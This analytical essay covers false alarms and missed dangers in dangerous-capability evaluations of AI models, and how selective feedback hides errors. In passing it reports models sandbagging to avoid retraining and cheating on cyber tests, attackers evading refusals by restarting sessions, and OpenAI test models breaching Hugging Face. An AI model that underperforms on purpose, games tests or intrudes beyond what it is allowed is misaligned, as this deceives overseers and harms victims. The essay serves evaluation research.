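# False alarms and missed dangers in AI evaluation, and which of them become visible

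## What an evaluator decides and the two ways to be wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone, or the model itself, cause serious harm. An evaluator may have the model try to break into a well-defended computer network, or check whether it can talk an untrained person through growing a virus. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge among the things to test, along with psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, that companies and governments rely partly on such tests when they decide about releasing models.

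Evaluators can rarely test the harm directly. They do not let a novice grow a dangerous virus to see whether the model helps, for example, so they score substitutes such as written laboratory protocols, hacking puzzles and attacks on simulated networks.

The evaluator may be the developer's own team, an outside firm or a public institute. OpenAI tests its models in-house. The security firm Irregular ran its own attack suites on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and published the scores in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber skills of the model Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, CAISI, and found it behind the leading closed American models.

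Astra is also a good example of how a result becomes a decision, because OpenAI described the step in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of capability in advance. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of testing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level called High. OpenAI tightened its security controls, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new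 requirements. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that OpenAI unveiled the model on 3 September with a Critical rating, after delaying public access and adding controls.

An evaluator can't reach such a verdict from test scores alone. On the part of Irregular's suite that uses real software and hardware, Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges graded Hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none graded Elite. Someone has to judge whether that amounts to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI relied on expert assessments as well as scores.

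An evaluator decides whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and a clearance is the verdict that it is not. A restriction is any limit placed on a model because of a danger verdict, and it can be mild. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, safeguards routed higher-risk requests to less capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, is likewise open only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A withheld model is one that its developer keeps from general release, even if chosen partners use it every day.

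### Verdict and truth

Set the verdict against the truth and there are four possible results.

| | Release would cause serious harm | Release would not cause serious harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Evaluator judges the model dangerous** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **Evaluator clears the model** | Missed danger | Correct clearance |

The columns stand for the ground truth against which one would score the verdict, namely what would happen if the developer released the model without the restriction. Once the restriction is in place, nobody can observe that outcome (statisticians call this the problem of selective labels). The table also simplifies harm, which comes in degrees, so someone has to decide where "serious" begins.

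Many real verdicts are more hedged than the top row suggests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a weaker claim than "this model is dangerous", but it belongs in the top row because it leads to restriction. If the model was in fact harmless, the verdict was a false alarm, even though the company was right that it could not rule out the danger at the time.

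Statisticians call the two errors type I and type II, but writers on drug regulation use these terms in opposite senses. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, call approving an unsafe drug a type II error and failing to approve a beneficial one a type I error. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, call approving a bad product a type I error, as does *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay on the American drug regulator.

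A type I error means rejecting a "null hypothesis" that is true. The writer chooses the null, so two writers can use the label for opposite mistakes and both be correct. An exercise in MacEwan University's *Type I and Type II Errors* starts from the null that a nuclear reactor is safe, so the type I error is to turn down a safe reactor. If the null were that the reactor is unsafe, the type I error would be to approve a dangerous one. Readers therefore need to know the null to understand which mistake "type I" or "type II" refers to. They don't need it to understand "false alarm" and "missed danger". Papers on AI testing also use the term "false negatives", usually meaning dangerous capabilities that a test failed to find.

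### Three claims in one verdict

A verdict that a model is dangerous usually combines three claims: a capability claim about what the model can do, a harm claim about how much damage its release would cause, and a decision claim that restricting it was the right response. Any of these can be wrong while the others are correct, and people who argue about whether a warning was right are often arguing about different claims.

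An attacker needs more than a capable model to cause harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height and an actor's skills, money and equipment to a ladder. The model adds rungs. A state laboratory may already be just below the gate, so that a few more rungs are enough to reach it, while a novice with the same model may remain far below. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available. If attackers already have an equally good tool, even a very capable model may add little harm.

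In virology, the capability claim held up but the harm claim did not. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory uplift trial with 153 people, using models from mid-2025, access to AI had no significant effect on whether participants completed the multistage work. A trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and it covers only the models of its time. Still, it would have been wrong to infer from the written protocols that those models greatly improved novices' bench skills. Propaganda is a simpler example, because a model can produce it in any quantity and the model's owner may still have no audience.

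The gap between a test result and actual danger has another part when the worry is that the model itself will act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that completing a task in a test is, by itself, little evidence of when a system will attempt the task elsewhere, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment allows the feared consequences.

The decision claim can be wrong even when a model is both capable and harmful. Suppose criminals would use a model to find holes in software, and defenders would use it to find and close the same holes. A restriction on both groups may leave the software less secure. CSIS argues for this reason against restricting cyber-capable models too tightly, and for giving defenders access first. Whether that is right for a given model depends on how fast defenders can patch, which no capability test measures.

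A model's column in the table depends on the harm claim. A developer who proves that its withheld model found thousands of software flaws has defended the capability claim, but the warning may still have been a false alarm.

### Elicitation, and what a failed test means

Capability claims pose a particular difficulty because a model's score depends heavily on how hard the tester tries to draw out its best performance. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, tools, further training, or "scaffolding", which is software that lets a model run code, check the result and try again.

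*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. An evaluator who cleared the model because of the 5% result would have mistaken a limit of the test setup for a limit of the model. Barnett and Thiergart's general rule is that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure does not set an upper bound.

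Current models show the same effect when only the amount of work they are allowed to do changes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests at different budgets of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in one cyber suite only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. The institute also estimates a "time horizon", which here means the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A low budget cuts off the longest tasks first, including full attacks on a network. In one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

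More compute does not help on every test. On a health benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. This suggests that evaluators can partly distinguish a weak test from a weak model by raising the budget until the score stops climbing. A score that has levelled off is much better evidence for clearing a model than a single low score, though other tools or further training might still have raised the scores at every budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, argues that a capability claim is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it doesn't explain how the capability was elicited.

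A test can fail for other reasons too:

- The model refuses. Safety training makes models decline dangerous requests, which hides what they could do for someone who got past the refusals. Some evaluators therefore test "helpful-only" versions without that training.
- The tester lacks access or time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that outside evaluators often get little of either, and argue that wider access would reduce false negatives.
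- The model underperforms, a behaviour known as sandbagging. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment in which several models did worse at arithmetic after researchers told them that a high score could lead to retraining that removed the skill.

For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart say that enough elicitation means the evaluator is better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. An evaluator can plausibly meet that standard against amateurs, but much less plausibly against a state. The standard also means that a clearance can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because as computing gets cheaper, a criminal group can afford elicitation that only a laboratory could afford at the time of the test.

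Passed tests can also mislead, so the lower-bound rule does not always hold. Bengio and colleagues note that models can reach correct answers on multiple-choice tests through shortcuts, which inflates their scores. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator who trusts such a score can raise a false alarm about a skill the model does not have.

### A wrong verdict may still be a reasonable one

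Suppose an evaluator looks at ten models and gives each a 10% chance of causing grave harm. If the estimates are good, about one of the ten is dangerous, so if the evaluator restricts them all, about nine of the ten warnings are false alarms. This can still be the sensible policy. If each restriction loses 1 unit of benefit and releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, restricting all ten loses 10 units, while clearing all ten does about 100 units of harm.

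In general, suppose a harm of size *H* has probability *p*, and a restriction would fully prevent it but cause a loss of *C*. Restricting is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. At a 10% chance, the harm has to be more than ten times as large as the loss from restricting. If it is only five times as large, restricting all ten models still loses 10 units and clearing them loses about 5, so clearing them is better. If a restriction prevents only half the harm, the probability needed to justify it doubles.

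The same reasoning applies to missed dangers. Suppose an evaluator has good grounds for putting a model's risk at one in a thousand and clears it. If the model then does damage, the evaluator has missed a danger but has not necessarily judged badly. Someone who restricts a model on a hunch, meanwhile, may turn out to be right.

Counting errors is therefore a poor way to judge an evaluator. A better check would be whether about one in ten of the models given a 10% chance of being dangerous turn out to be dangerous. This requires the evaluator to state a probability, and OpenAI's August announcement about Astra gave none. "Cannot rule out" is compatible with both a 2% chance and a 60% chance, which call for different decisions if the restriction has serious downsides. Even if Astra had proved harmless, that would not have shown the statement to be wrong.

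## How a decision hides the outcome that would test it

A judge who decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail is predicting whether he would stay out of trouble and come back for his hearing if released. If the judge releases him, everyone knows within months whether he did, but if he is detained, nobody ever finds out, because a man in jail can't miss his court date. Even if he would have behaved perfectly at home, nothing he does in jail can show it.

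*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, and labels are selective when the decisions being judged also determine which outcomes can be observed. Let *X* be everything on file about a defendant, let *D* = 1 mean release and *D* = 0 detention, and let *Y* = 1 mean that the defendant would get into trouble if released. The court's records contain *X* and *D* for every defendant, but *Y* only when *D* = 1.

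*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that someone who studies such records estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance of trouble among people with a given file whom a judge released, when the quantity of interest is P(*Y* | *X*), the chance for everyone with that file. The two differ if judges notice things that aren't in the file, such as family members in court, because the people they release are then better risks than their files suggest.

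Clearing an AI model corresponds to releasing a defendant, and restricting it corresponds to detention. If a developer withholds a model completely, the record looks the same whether the warning was correct or a false alarm. A missed danger in a model that the evaluator clears can come to light, though it may still go unfound for other reasons.

This also makes some criticisms of an evaluator much easier to check than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company that wanted to know whether software could do better than its loan officers. When the officers had made a loan that the software would have refused, the company could look up whether the borrower had repaid. When the officers had refused a loan that the software would have made, there was no repayment record to check. Likewise, a critic who thinks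 an AI evaluator is too lax can look for damage caused by the models it released, but a critic who thinks it is too strict has no outcomes to examine, because the blocked models were never released.

### Verification bias and ordinary sampling bias

Doctors have known about a similar problem, called verification bias, for decades. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which determines whether a man has cancer, only if his PSA level is above some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about cancer in men below it.

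Suppose 1,000 men take such a test. All 100 who test positive have a biopsy, and 80 of them have cancer. Of the 900 who test negative, only 90 have a biopsy, and 9 of those have cancer. Among the biopsied men, the test caught 80 of 89 cancers, or 90%. But if the 90 are typical of the 900, about 90 of the men who tested negative have cancer, and the test caught only 80 of 170 cancers, or 47%. Among the biopsied men, the test correctly cleared 81 of 101 healthy men, or 80%, but on the same assumption it cleared about 810 of 830 overall, or 98%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes this pattern, in which a test looks better than it is at catching disease and worse than it is at recognising health.

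Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that scales up from the verified patients in this way. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the correction requires the test result alone to determine who gets the definitive test. If doctors also send men for biopsy because of their symptoms, the biopsied 90 are no longer typical. The simulation study found that the correction also works badly when there are few false negatives to count. In the example, each cancer among the 90 biopsied men stands for ten, so the test's estimated catch rate is 89% if the doctors find one and 80% if they find two.

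Unlike in PSA screening, no correction can recover the missing outcome in a bail decision. A doctor can still do a biopsy to find out whether a man with a low PSA level has cancer, but a detained defendant was never at home, so there is no conduct there to check. The hidden errors are also opposite. Doctors follow up alarming results, so the disease they miss stays hidden, whereas courts observe only the people they considered safe enough to release and can't see which of the people they detained were harmless.

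Ordinary sampling bias is milder than either. If a telephone poll reaches too few young people, the pollster can correct for this by giving each young respondent more weight. If young people had one third of the average chance of being sampled, each one who answers counts three times. This works only if everyone had some chance of being sampled. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels, since the cases that look clearest to the decision-maker never get an outcome. In New Hampshire, for example, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If no murder suspects are released, there are no outcomes to weight, so the method can't estimate how they would behave.

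For the same reason, more data of the same kind doesn't help. Ten times as many bail records would contain ten times as many released shoplifters but still no released murder suspects. The extra records would tell us more about the people judges release, when we need to know about the people they detain. Likewise, an evaluator that clears more AI models learns more only about the kind it clears.

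A pattern learned from the visible cases can be reversed in the hidden ones. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three AI models to read electrocardiograms, using only heart patients whom doctors had sent for catheterisation, an invasive test of the arteries. They scored each model by how often it ranked a patient with the condition above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.74 and 0.77 on catheterised patients, but between 0.38 and 0.48 on untested patients, for whom the researchers had to use serious cardiac events within 30 days as a stand-in for the condition.

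Doctors send a patient with a normal-looking electrocardiogram for an invasive test only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood marker. Among tested patients, a normal-looking electrocardiogram can therefore be associated with disease, and a model trained only on those patients learns to treat it as a sign of disease.

Something similar could happen with AI evaluations. An evaluator might clear a model with high hacking scores only when other evidence is reassuring, for example because attackers already have equally good tools. Those models would cause little trouble, so high scores would look harmless to anyone who compared scores with outcomes among cleared models.

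### One hundred models

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator judges 100 models, restricting 20 and clearing 80. Four of the cleared models later prove dangerous. For now, we assume these are the only missed dangers.

The evaluator was right about 76 of the 80 models it cleared (95%). Nothing that happened afterwards shows how many of the 20 restricted models really were dangerous, so that number, *r*, could be anything from 0 to 20. The evaluator caught *r* of the *r* + 4 dangerous models and cleared 76 of the 96 − *r* safe ones.

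The same record fits both a useless evaluator and a very good one. If every warning was a false alarm, the evaluator caught none of the 4 dangerous models and cleared 76 of the 96 safe ones (79%). If every warning was right, it caught 20 of the 24 dangerous models (83%) and cleared all 76 safe ones.

It is also consistent with an evaluator who guesses. If *r* is 1, then 5% of the 20 restricted models were dangerous, the same rate as among the cleared ones, so choosing 20 models at random would have done as well on average.

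Now suppose people find only half of the missed dangers, so there were really 8. The formulas become *r* / (*r* + 8) and 72 / (92 − *r*).

| Restricted models that were really dangerous (*r*) | Dangerous models caught, if 4 missed | Safe models cleared, if 4 missed | Dangerous models caught, if 8 missed | Safe models cleared, if 8 missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 79% | 0% | 78% |
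| 5 | 56% | 84% | 38% | 83% |
| 10 | 71% | 88% | 56% | 88% |
| 20 | 83% | 100% | 71% | 100% |

The share of dangerous models caught now lies between 0% and 71%, and the share of safe models cleared lies between 78% and 100%. The evaluator's best possible performance is clearly worse than before, but the evaluator doesn't know this because it still sees only 4 misses. Most of the uncertainty, however, comes from *r*. Even finding every missed danger among the 80 cleared models would leave *r* just as uncertain.

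D'Amour describes the same way of setting limits for loans. One first assumes that every applicant whom only the software would have accepted would default, then that they would all repay. The true figure lies between the two results, and the range widens as the number of such applicants grows. Narrowing it requires further assumptions or some of these applicants' missing outcomes. Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers can sometimes supply those outcomes.

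### What an honest evaluator learns from one-sided feedback

Suppose an evaluator gives each model a danger score from 0 to 100 and restricts everything above 60. A cleared model with a score of 55 then does serious damage, so the evaluator lowers the cut-off to 50. Discovering that a model with a score of 70 is harmless would be a reason to raise the cut-off again, but nobody discovers this while the model is restricted, so the cut-off can only move down. The evaluator's visible record improves with each step, partly because it clears fewer models that could do damage, while the number of harmless models under restriction grows.

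This drift towards caution depends on which kind of error becomes visible. If missed dangers stayed hidden and false alarms were discovered quickly, the same habit of adjusting after each visible error would make the evaluator steadily more lenient.

An evaluator can resist the drift by learning from its successes as well. If it has cleared a dozen models just below the cut-off and none has caused harm, that is some evidence that the cut-off is too strict. The strength of that evidence depends on whether any harm would have come to light, and it is only weak evidence about models far above the cut-off.

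Computer scientists call this problem apple tasting, after a model analysed in *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000). A learner meets a series of apples and must taste each one or throw it away. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the learner only finds out which kind an apple was by tasting it. Clearing an AI model corresponds to tasting an apple, so a missed danger corresponds to tasting a rotten apple and a false alarm to throwing away a good one.

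*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) restates the central result of that earlier work. Suppose a learner is told the truth about every apple and, before working out the rule, bites at most *B* rotten apples and discards at most *G* good ones. It can be converted into a learner that is told the truth only about the apples it tastes, and whose expected number of mistakes over *T* apples is at most *B* + 2√(*TG*). The limit on visible errors, *B*, enters this bound unchanged, but the limit on hidden errors, *G*, is replaced by a much larger term that grows with the number of apples.

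The square root comes from a trade-off. To discover its hidden mistakes, the learner has to taste some of the apples it would otherwise throw away. If it tastes a random fraction *p* of them, it takes at most about *pT* extra rotten bites. A mistaken habit of throwing away good apples lasts, on average, for 1/*p* such apples before a random taste exposes it, so *G* mistakes become *G*/*p*. The sum *pT* + *G*/*p* is smallest when *p* = √(*G*/*T*), where it equals 2√(*TG*).

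With *B* = 4 and *G* = 4, the fully informed learner makes at most 8 mistakes. Over 100 apples, the apple taster's guarantee is at most 44 mistakes, which requires tasting one in five of the apples it believes to be rotten. Over 10,000 apples, the guarantee is at most 404 mistakes, about 4% of cases, and tasting one in fifty is enough. The theory is therefore much more reassuring for someone sorting a great many apples than for someone sorting a hundred.

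Learning which few things are bad is also far easier than learning which few are good. Raman and colleagues compare a world in which one unknown kind of apple is rotten with a world in which only one unknown kind is good. When one kind is rotten, the learner tastes everything and makes a single mistake. When only one kind is good, the learner must keep biting into rotten apples to find it, and its mistakes grow roughly with the square root of the number of apples. An evaluator who clears by default will therefore find the exceptions sooner than one who restricts by default, but only by letting them do damage.

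The remedy is hard to apply to AI because the theory counts every mistake as equal. A rotten apple is merely unpleasant, but it would be outrageous for an evaluator to release a random fifth of the models it believed capable of catastrophe, however much it learned. Without such trials, the guarantee no longer applies.

Choosing the order of cases helps somewhat. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner pick which apple to consider next, as a company picks which job applicants to interview. For some problems, the number of mistakes then grows only as the logarithm of the number of cases, or stays constant. For others, it still grows as the square root of that number or faster. An AI evaluator has less choice than the company because it receives models in the order developers finish them.

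### Filling in the missing outcomes

One-sided feedback doesn't necessarily spoil people's judgement. In *Constructivist Coding*, a set of experiments published in *Psychological Science*, people who learned a decision task from selective feedback performed no worse for it. They had reconstructed their experience from their general knowledge of the task rather than simply storing the outcomes they saw. This evidence comes from a simple decision task, though, and reconstruction helps only if the general knowledge behind it is sound. An evaluator who assumes that nearly all restricted models were dangerous will remember those restrictions as a long series of successes.

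In intensive care, such a belief can confirm itself. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could tell whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or because another fatal complication came first. When a pessimistic doctor ends treatment, the patient dies, and the death looks like proof that the doctor was right. If researchers record all such deaths as failures to recover, a model trained on them mostly learns to predict when doctors end treatment.

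For each of these patients, Shen and colleagues used three to five experts' estimates of the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. They treated these estimates as opinions and kept them separate from known outcomes. Several prediction models that ranked the known cases about equally well gave quite different probabilities for the unknown ones. Good performance on the known cases therefore doesn't show which model to trust on the unknown ones.

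Outside experts could give similar estimates for restricted AI models, which would be better than leaving those cases out. De-Arteaga and colleagues go further and treat the experts' prediction as the outcome wherever experts consistently agree. They acknowledge that experts may also agree because they share a misconception. This is a serious worry in AI, where evaluators read the same papers and often use similar tests.

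The worst way to handle a missing outcome is to assume one without noticing. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, describe medical datasets in which every patient without a test result is counted as healthy. The equivalent in AI would be to count a withheld model as harmless because no disaster followed. It would be no better to count the model as dangerous because the evaluator judged it to be.

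The evaluator with the moving cut-off wants only to be right, and it goes wrong because of what it sees. Self-interest is a separate cause of error, and its effect depends on who is harmed by each kind of mistake. In D'Amour's lending example, a loan that goes bad mostly hurts the lender, while a mistaken refusal mostly hurts the applicant. A lender might therefore refuse too many people even if it knew exactly how many of them would have repaid. Better information corrects the honest evaluator's bias, but it may do nothing about career or commercial motives.

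### How well the comparison fits AI models

Courts decide thousands of fairly similar cases, while a developer may judge a handful of leading models in a year, each of which tends to be more capable than the last. Past outcomes therefore provide the least evidence about the models that matter most. For example, whatever happened after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence about OpenAI's later verdict on the stronger GPT-6 Astra.

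AI models also affect one another in a way that defendants mostly don't. The method that D'Amour discusses assumes that the outcome of one case does not depend on the decisions in others. But uplift depends on what else attackers can use, so the same model may be rightly flagged as dangerous in March but be harmless by September, and belong in a different column, if another company has released an equally capable one in between.

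In other respects AI evaluators are better off than judges. A developer can keep a withheld model on its servers and let others test it at any time, so the claim about its capabilities can still be checked, as a later biopsy can still find a cancer. The claim about harm is more like a bail decision, because it concerns what attackers would have done with a model they never had.

Restriction also comes in degrees, as bail does. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that American judges can release a defendant freely, release him under supervision or other conditions, set a sum of money, or detain him. Anthropic likewise restricted Mythos 5 only partly, giving it to selected cyberdefenders while the public got the more guarded Fable 5. Such an arrangement produces outcomes that complete withholding would not. The cyberdefenders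 learn what the model can do on real systems, and public use of Fable 5 shows how often people get past the safeguards.

Those outcomes also come from a selected group. Anthropic chose the partners because it trusted them, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how criminals would behave, just as the conduct of released shoplifters is weak evidence of how murder suspects would behave if released. If the guarded version causes no harm, the safeguards may have prevented it, or there may have been little harm to prevent.

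## How a missed danger comes to light, or does not

Developers often expect public use to reveal whatever testing missed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a set of proposals for governing the most capable models, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do. Users have found, for example, that language models solve harder problems when told to reason step by step, and years after GPT-3's release someone noticed that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

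These users had good reason to publicize what they found. A criminal who discovers that a cleared model can break into company networks would benefit from keeping it secret, so public use is a much better way to learn about a model's useful abilities than about its dangers.

### From harm to verdict

Harm exposes an evaluator's mistake only if four things happen in turn:

1. Someone uses the dangerous capability.
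2. Someone notices the harm.
3. An investigator traces the harm to a particular model.
4. The investigator reports this, and somebody connects the report with the earlier clearance.

Suppose the chances of these steps are 60%, 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The figures are invented, but multiplying them shows how quickly the chance of discovery shrinks:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

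Out of 100 missed dangers, about 6 would come to light. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that an evaluator had missed nothing. If it had missed ten dangers, each with an independent 6% chance of discovery, the chance that none had been found would be 0.94 to the power of 10, or about 54%. Even if every step toward discovery had a 90% chance, about a third of missed dangers would stay hidden.

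The chance that a missed danger comes to light also depends on the kind of harm. A hospital learns of a ransomware attack at once, because the attackers demand money, while a manufacturer may never learn that someone copied its designs. For a large and obvious attack, the calculation might be 0.6 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.43, about seven times as high. An evaluator that improves its tests only after misses become known will get better at catching obvious harms but remain weak on those that victims may not notice.

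*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 disclosed events from 2022 to 2026 involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools. Of these, 285 became public through researchers' demonstrations or responsible reports of vulnerabilities, and only 5 of them had caused harm. The other 202 were attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, and 179 of them had caused harm. The share of harmful events in the registry therefore depends mostly on how the events became public, and it does not show how often agents do harm.

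The registry also can't show how many events are missing from it. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tags in the next. If half the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake. Kumar and colleagues also found a lot of overlap, merging 115 duplicates out of 602 candidate reports, but they warn that it can't be used this way because their sources weren't random samples. Journalists and databases cover the same well-known incidents, so the overlap can be large even when most incidents are unknown. The details listed for each event, such as the agent's tools and the damage done, also don't include what an evaluator had concluded before release, so someone else has to connect the event to the evaluation.

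### Better elicitation after release

A missed danger can also come to light without anyone being harmed, if somebody shows that a cleared model can do more than its evaluator thought. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By May, *Voyager* (2023) had it playing Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world, gather materials and make tools. *Voyager* used GPT-4 through OpenAI's ordinary programming interface, without retraining it, and added software that reported what was happening in the game, gave the model new tasks, had it check whether it had succeeded, and stored working code for reuse.

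The resulting agent travelled 2.3 times as far as agents built with earlier methods. Without the store of reusable code, it failed in all three attempts to reach the most advanced tools. The case shows how much outsiders could add to a released model in about two months, although playing Minecraft is harmless and the game interface meant that GPT-4 didn't have to read the screen or press keys.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement as such additions give. If a model with a web browser does as well as an unaided model trained with five times the computing power, the browser has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5 on some benchmark, and some were above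 20. Any further training the techniques required typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The estimates are rough because they rely on other people's published results, and a large gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks.

A group that could never afford to train a leading model may be able to improve one. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures that start below the capability level that evaluators currently consider dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could argue that a system is safe, also recommends a large margin. GPT-2 is so weak that later software is unlikely to make it catastrophic, but a developer can't say the same of a model that only just passes an evaluation. A wider margin means more false alarms, because some models inside it would have stayed harmless.

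Getting a surprising performance out of a cleared model still settles only the capability claim, not the harm claim.

### Testing cleared models again

Evaluators can also look for dangers they missed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommends that developers keep reassessing a model after deployment and adjust or end the deployment if they find a problem. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests checking deployed models about every three months. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that evaluations can't run constantly in practice, so there will always be gaps between checks.

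A repeat test is most useful if something has changed since the last one, such as the tools, the computing budget or the tasks. Otherwise it mostly adds a few more attempts to a test the model has already failed.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how late such testing can be. They place danger on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. Suppose a model's true danger is a distance *d* above the threshold that calls for restriction, and the tests in that range have a constant sensitivity *k*. The chance that the evaluator fails to see that the model has crossed the threshold is then

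*e*^(−*kd*)

With *k* = 1, the evaluator misses 61% of models that are half a unit over the threshold, but only 5% of those that are three units over. An evaluator who tests each new generation will therefore tend to notice the crossing only when models are well past the threshold. An evaluator with no tests for anything above the threshold has *k* = 0 and misses every model above it, however often it repeats its tests. Bova and colleagues name competition between developers and uncertainty about AI progress as two reasons for such gaps in testing. Their model assumes that tests never overstate a danger, which can be wrong when models cheat, but this doesn't affect the delay.

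Testing after release can check an earlier verdict. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". GPT-6 Astra had by then been public for about three months. OpenAI had rated it Critical before release, so the result supported an earlier warning. If OpenAI had cleared the model, the same test would have exposed the mistake without anyone suffering an attack.

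When a missed danger comes to light, a developer can quickly add safeguards to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people hold. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted it on several websites. If a test in 2024 had revealed a danger in LLaMA, nobody could have withdrawn those copies.

### Reports of misuse

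A developer that hosts its own model can search the traffic for misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in attacks on about thirty organisations. Because the attackers were using Anthropic's servers, the company could connect the attacks to its own model. That didn't show whether an earlier clearance of the model had been wrong, which depends on how much the model added to what the attackers could already do.

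If attackers run an open model on their own computers, the developer has no traffic to search, so victims and security firms have to discover the attack. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the security firm CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly hand decisions to AI agents. In one attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the hacker chose the target and asked a model to find a way in, and 90 minutes later the agent had found and exploited a flaw. CrowdStrike's analyst Eric Loui told a conference in November 2026 that the safeguards on older models are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and ask again.

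CrowdStrike could recover the hacker's instructions in that case. An investigator who has only the damaged computers may not be able to tell whether an AI model was involved.

### Accidents during testing

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI identified the intruder as its own models, which it had been testing internally for hacking skills (dates from *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

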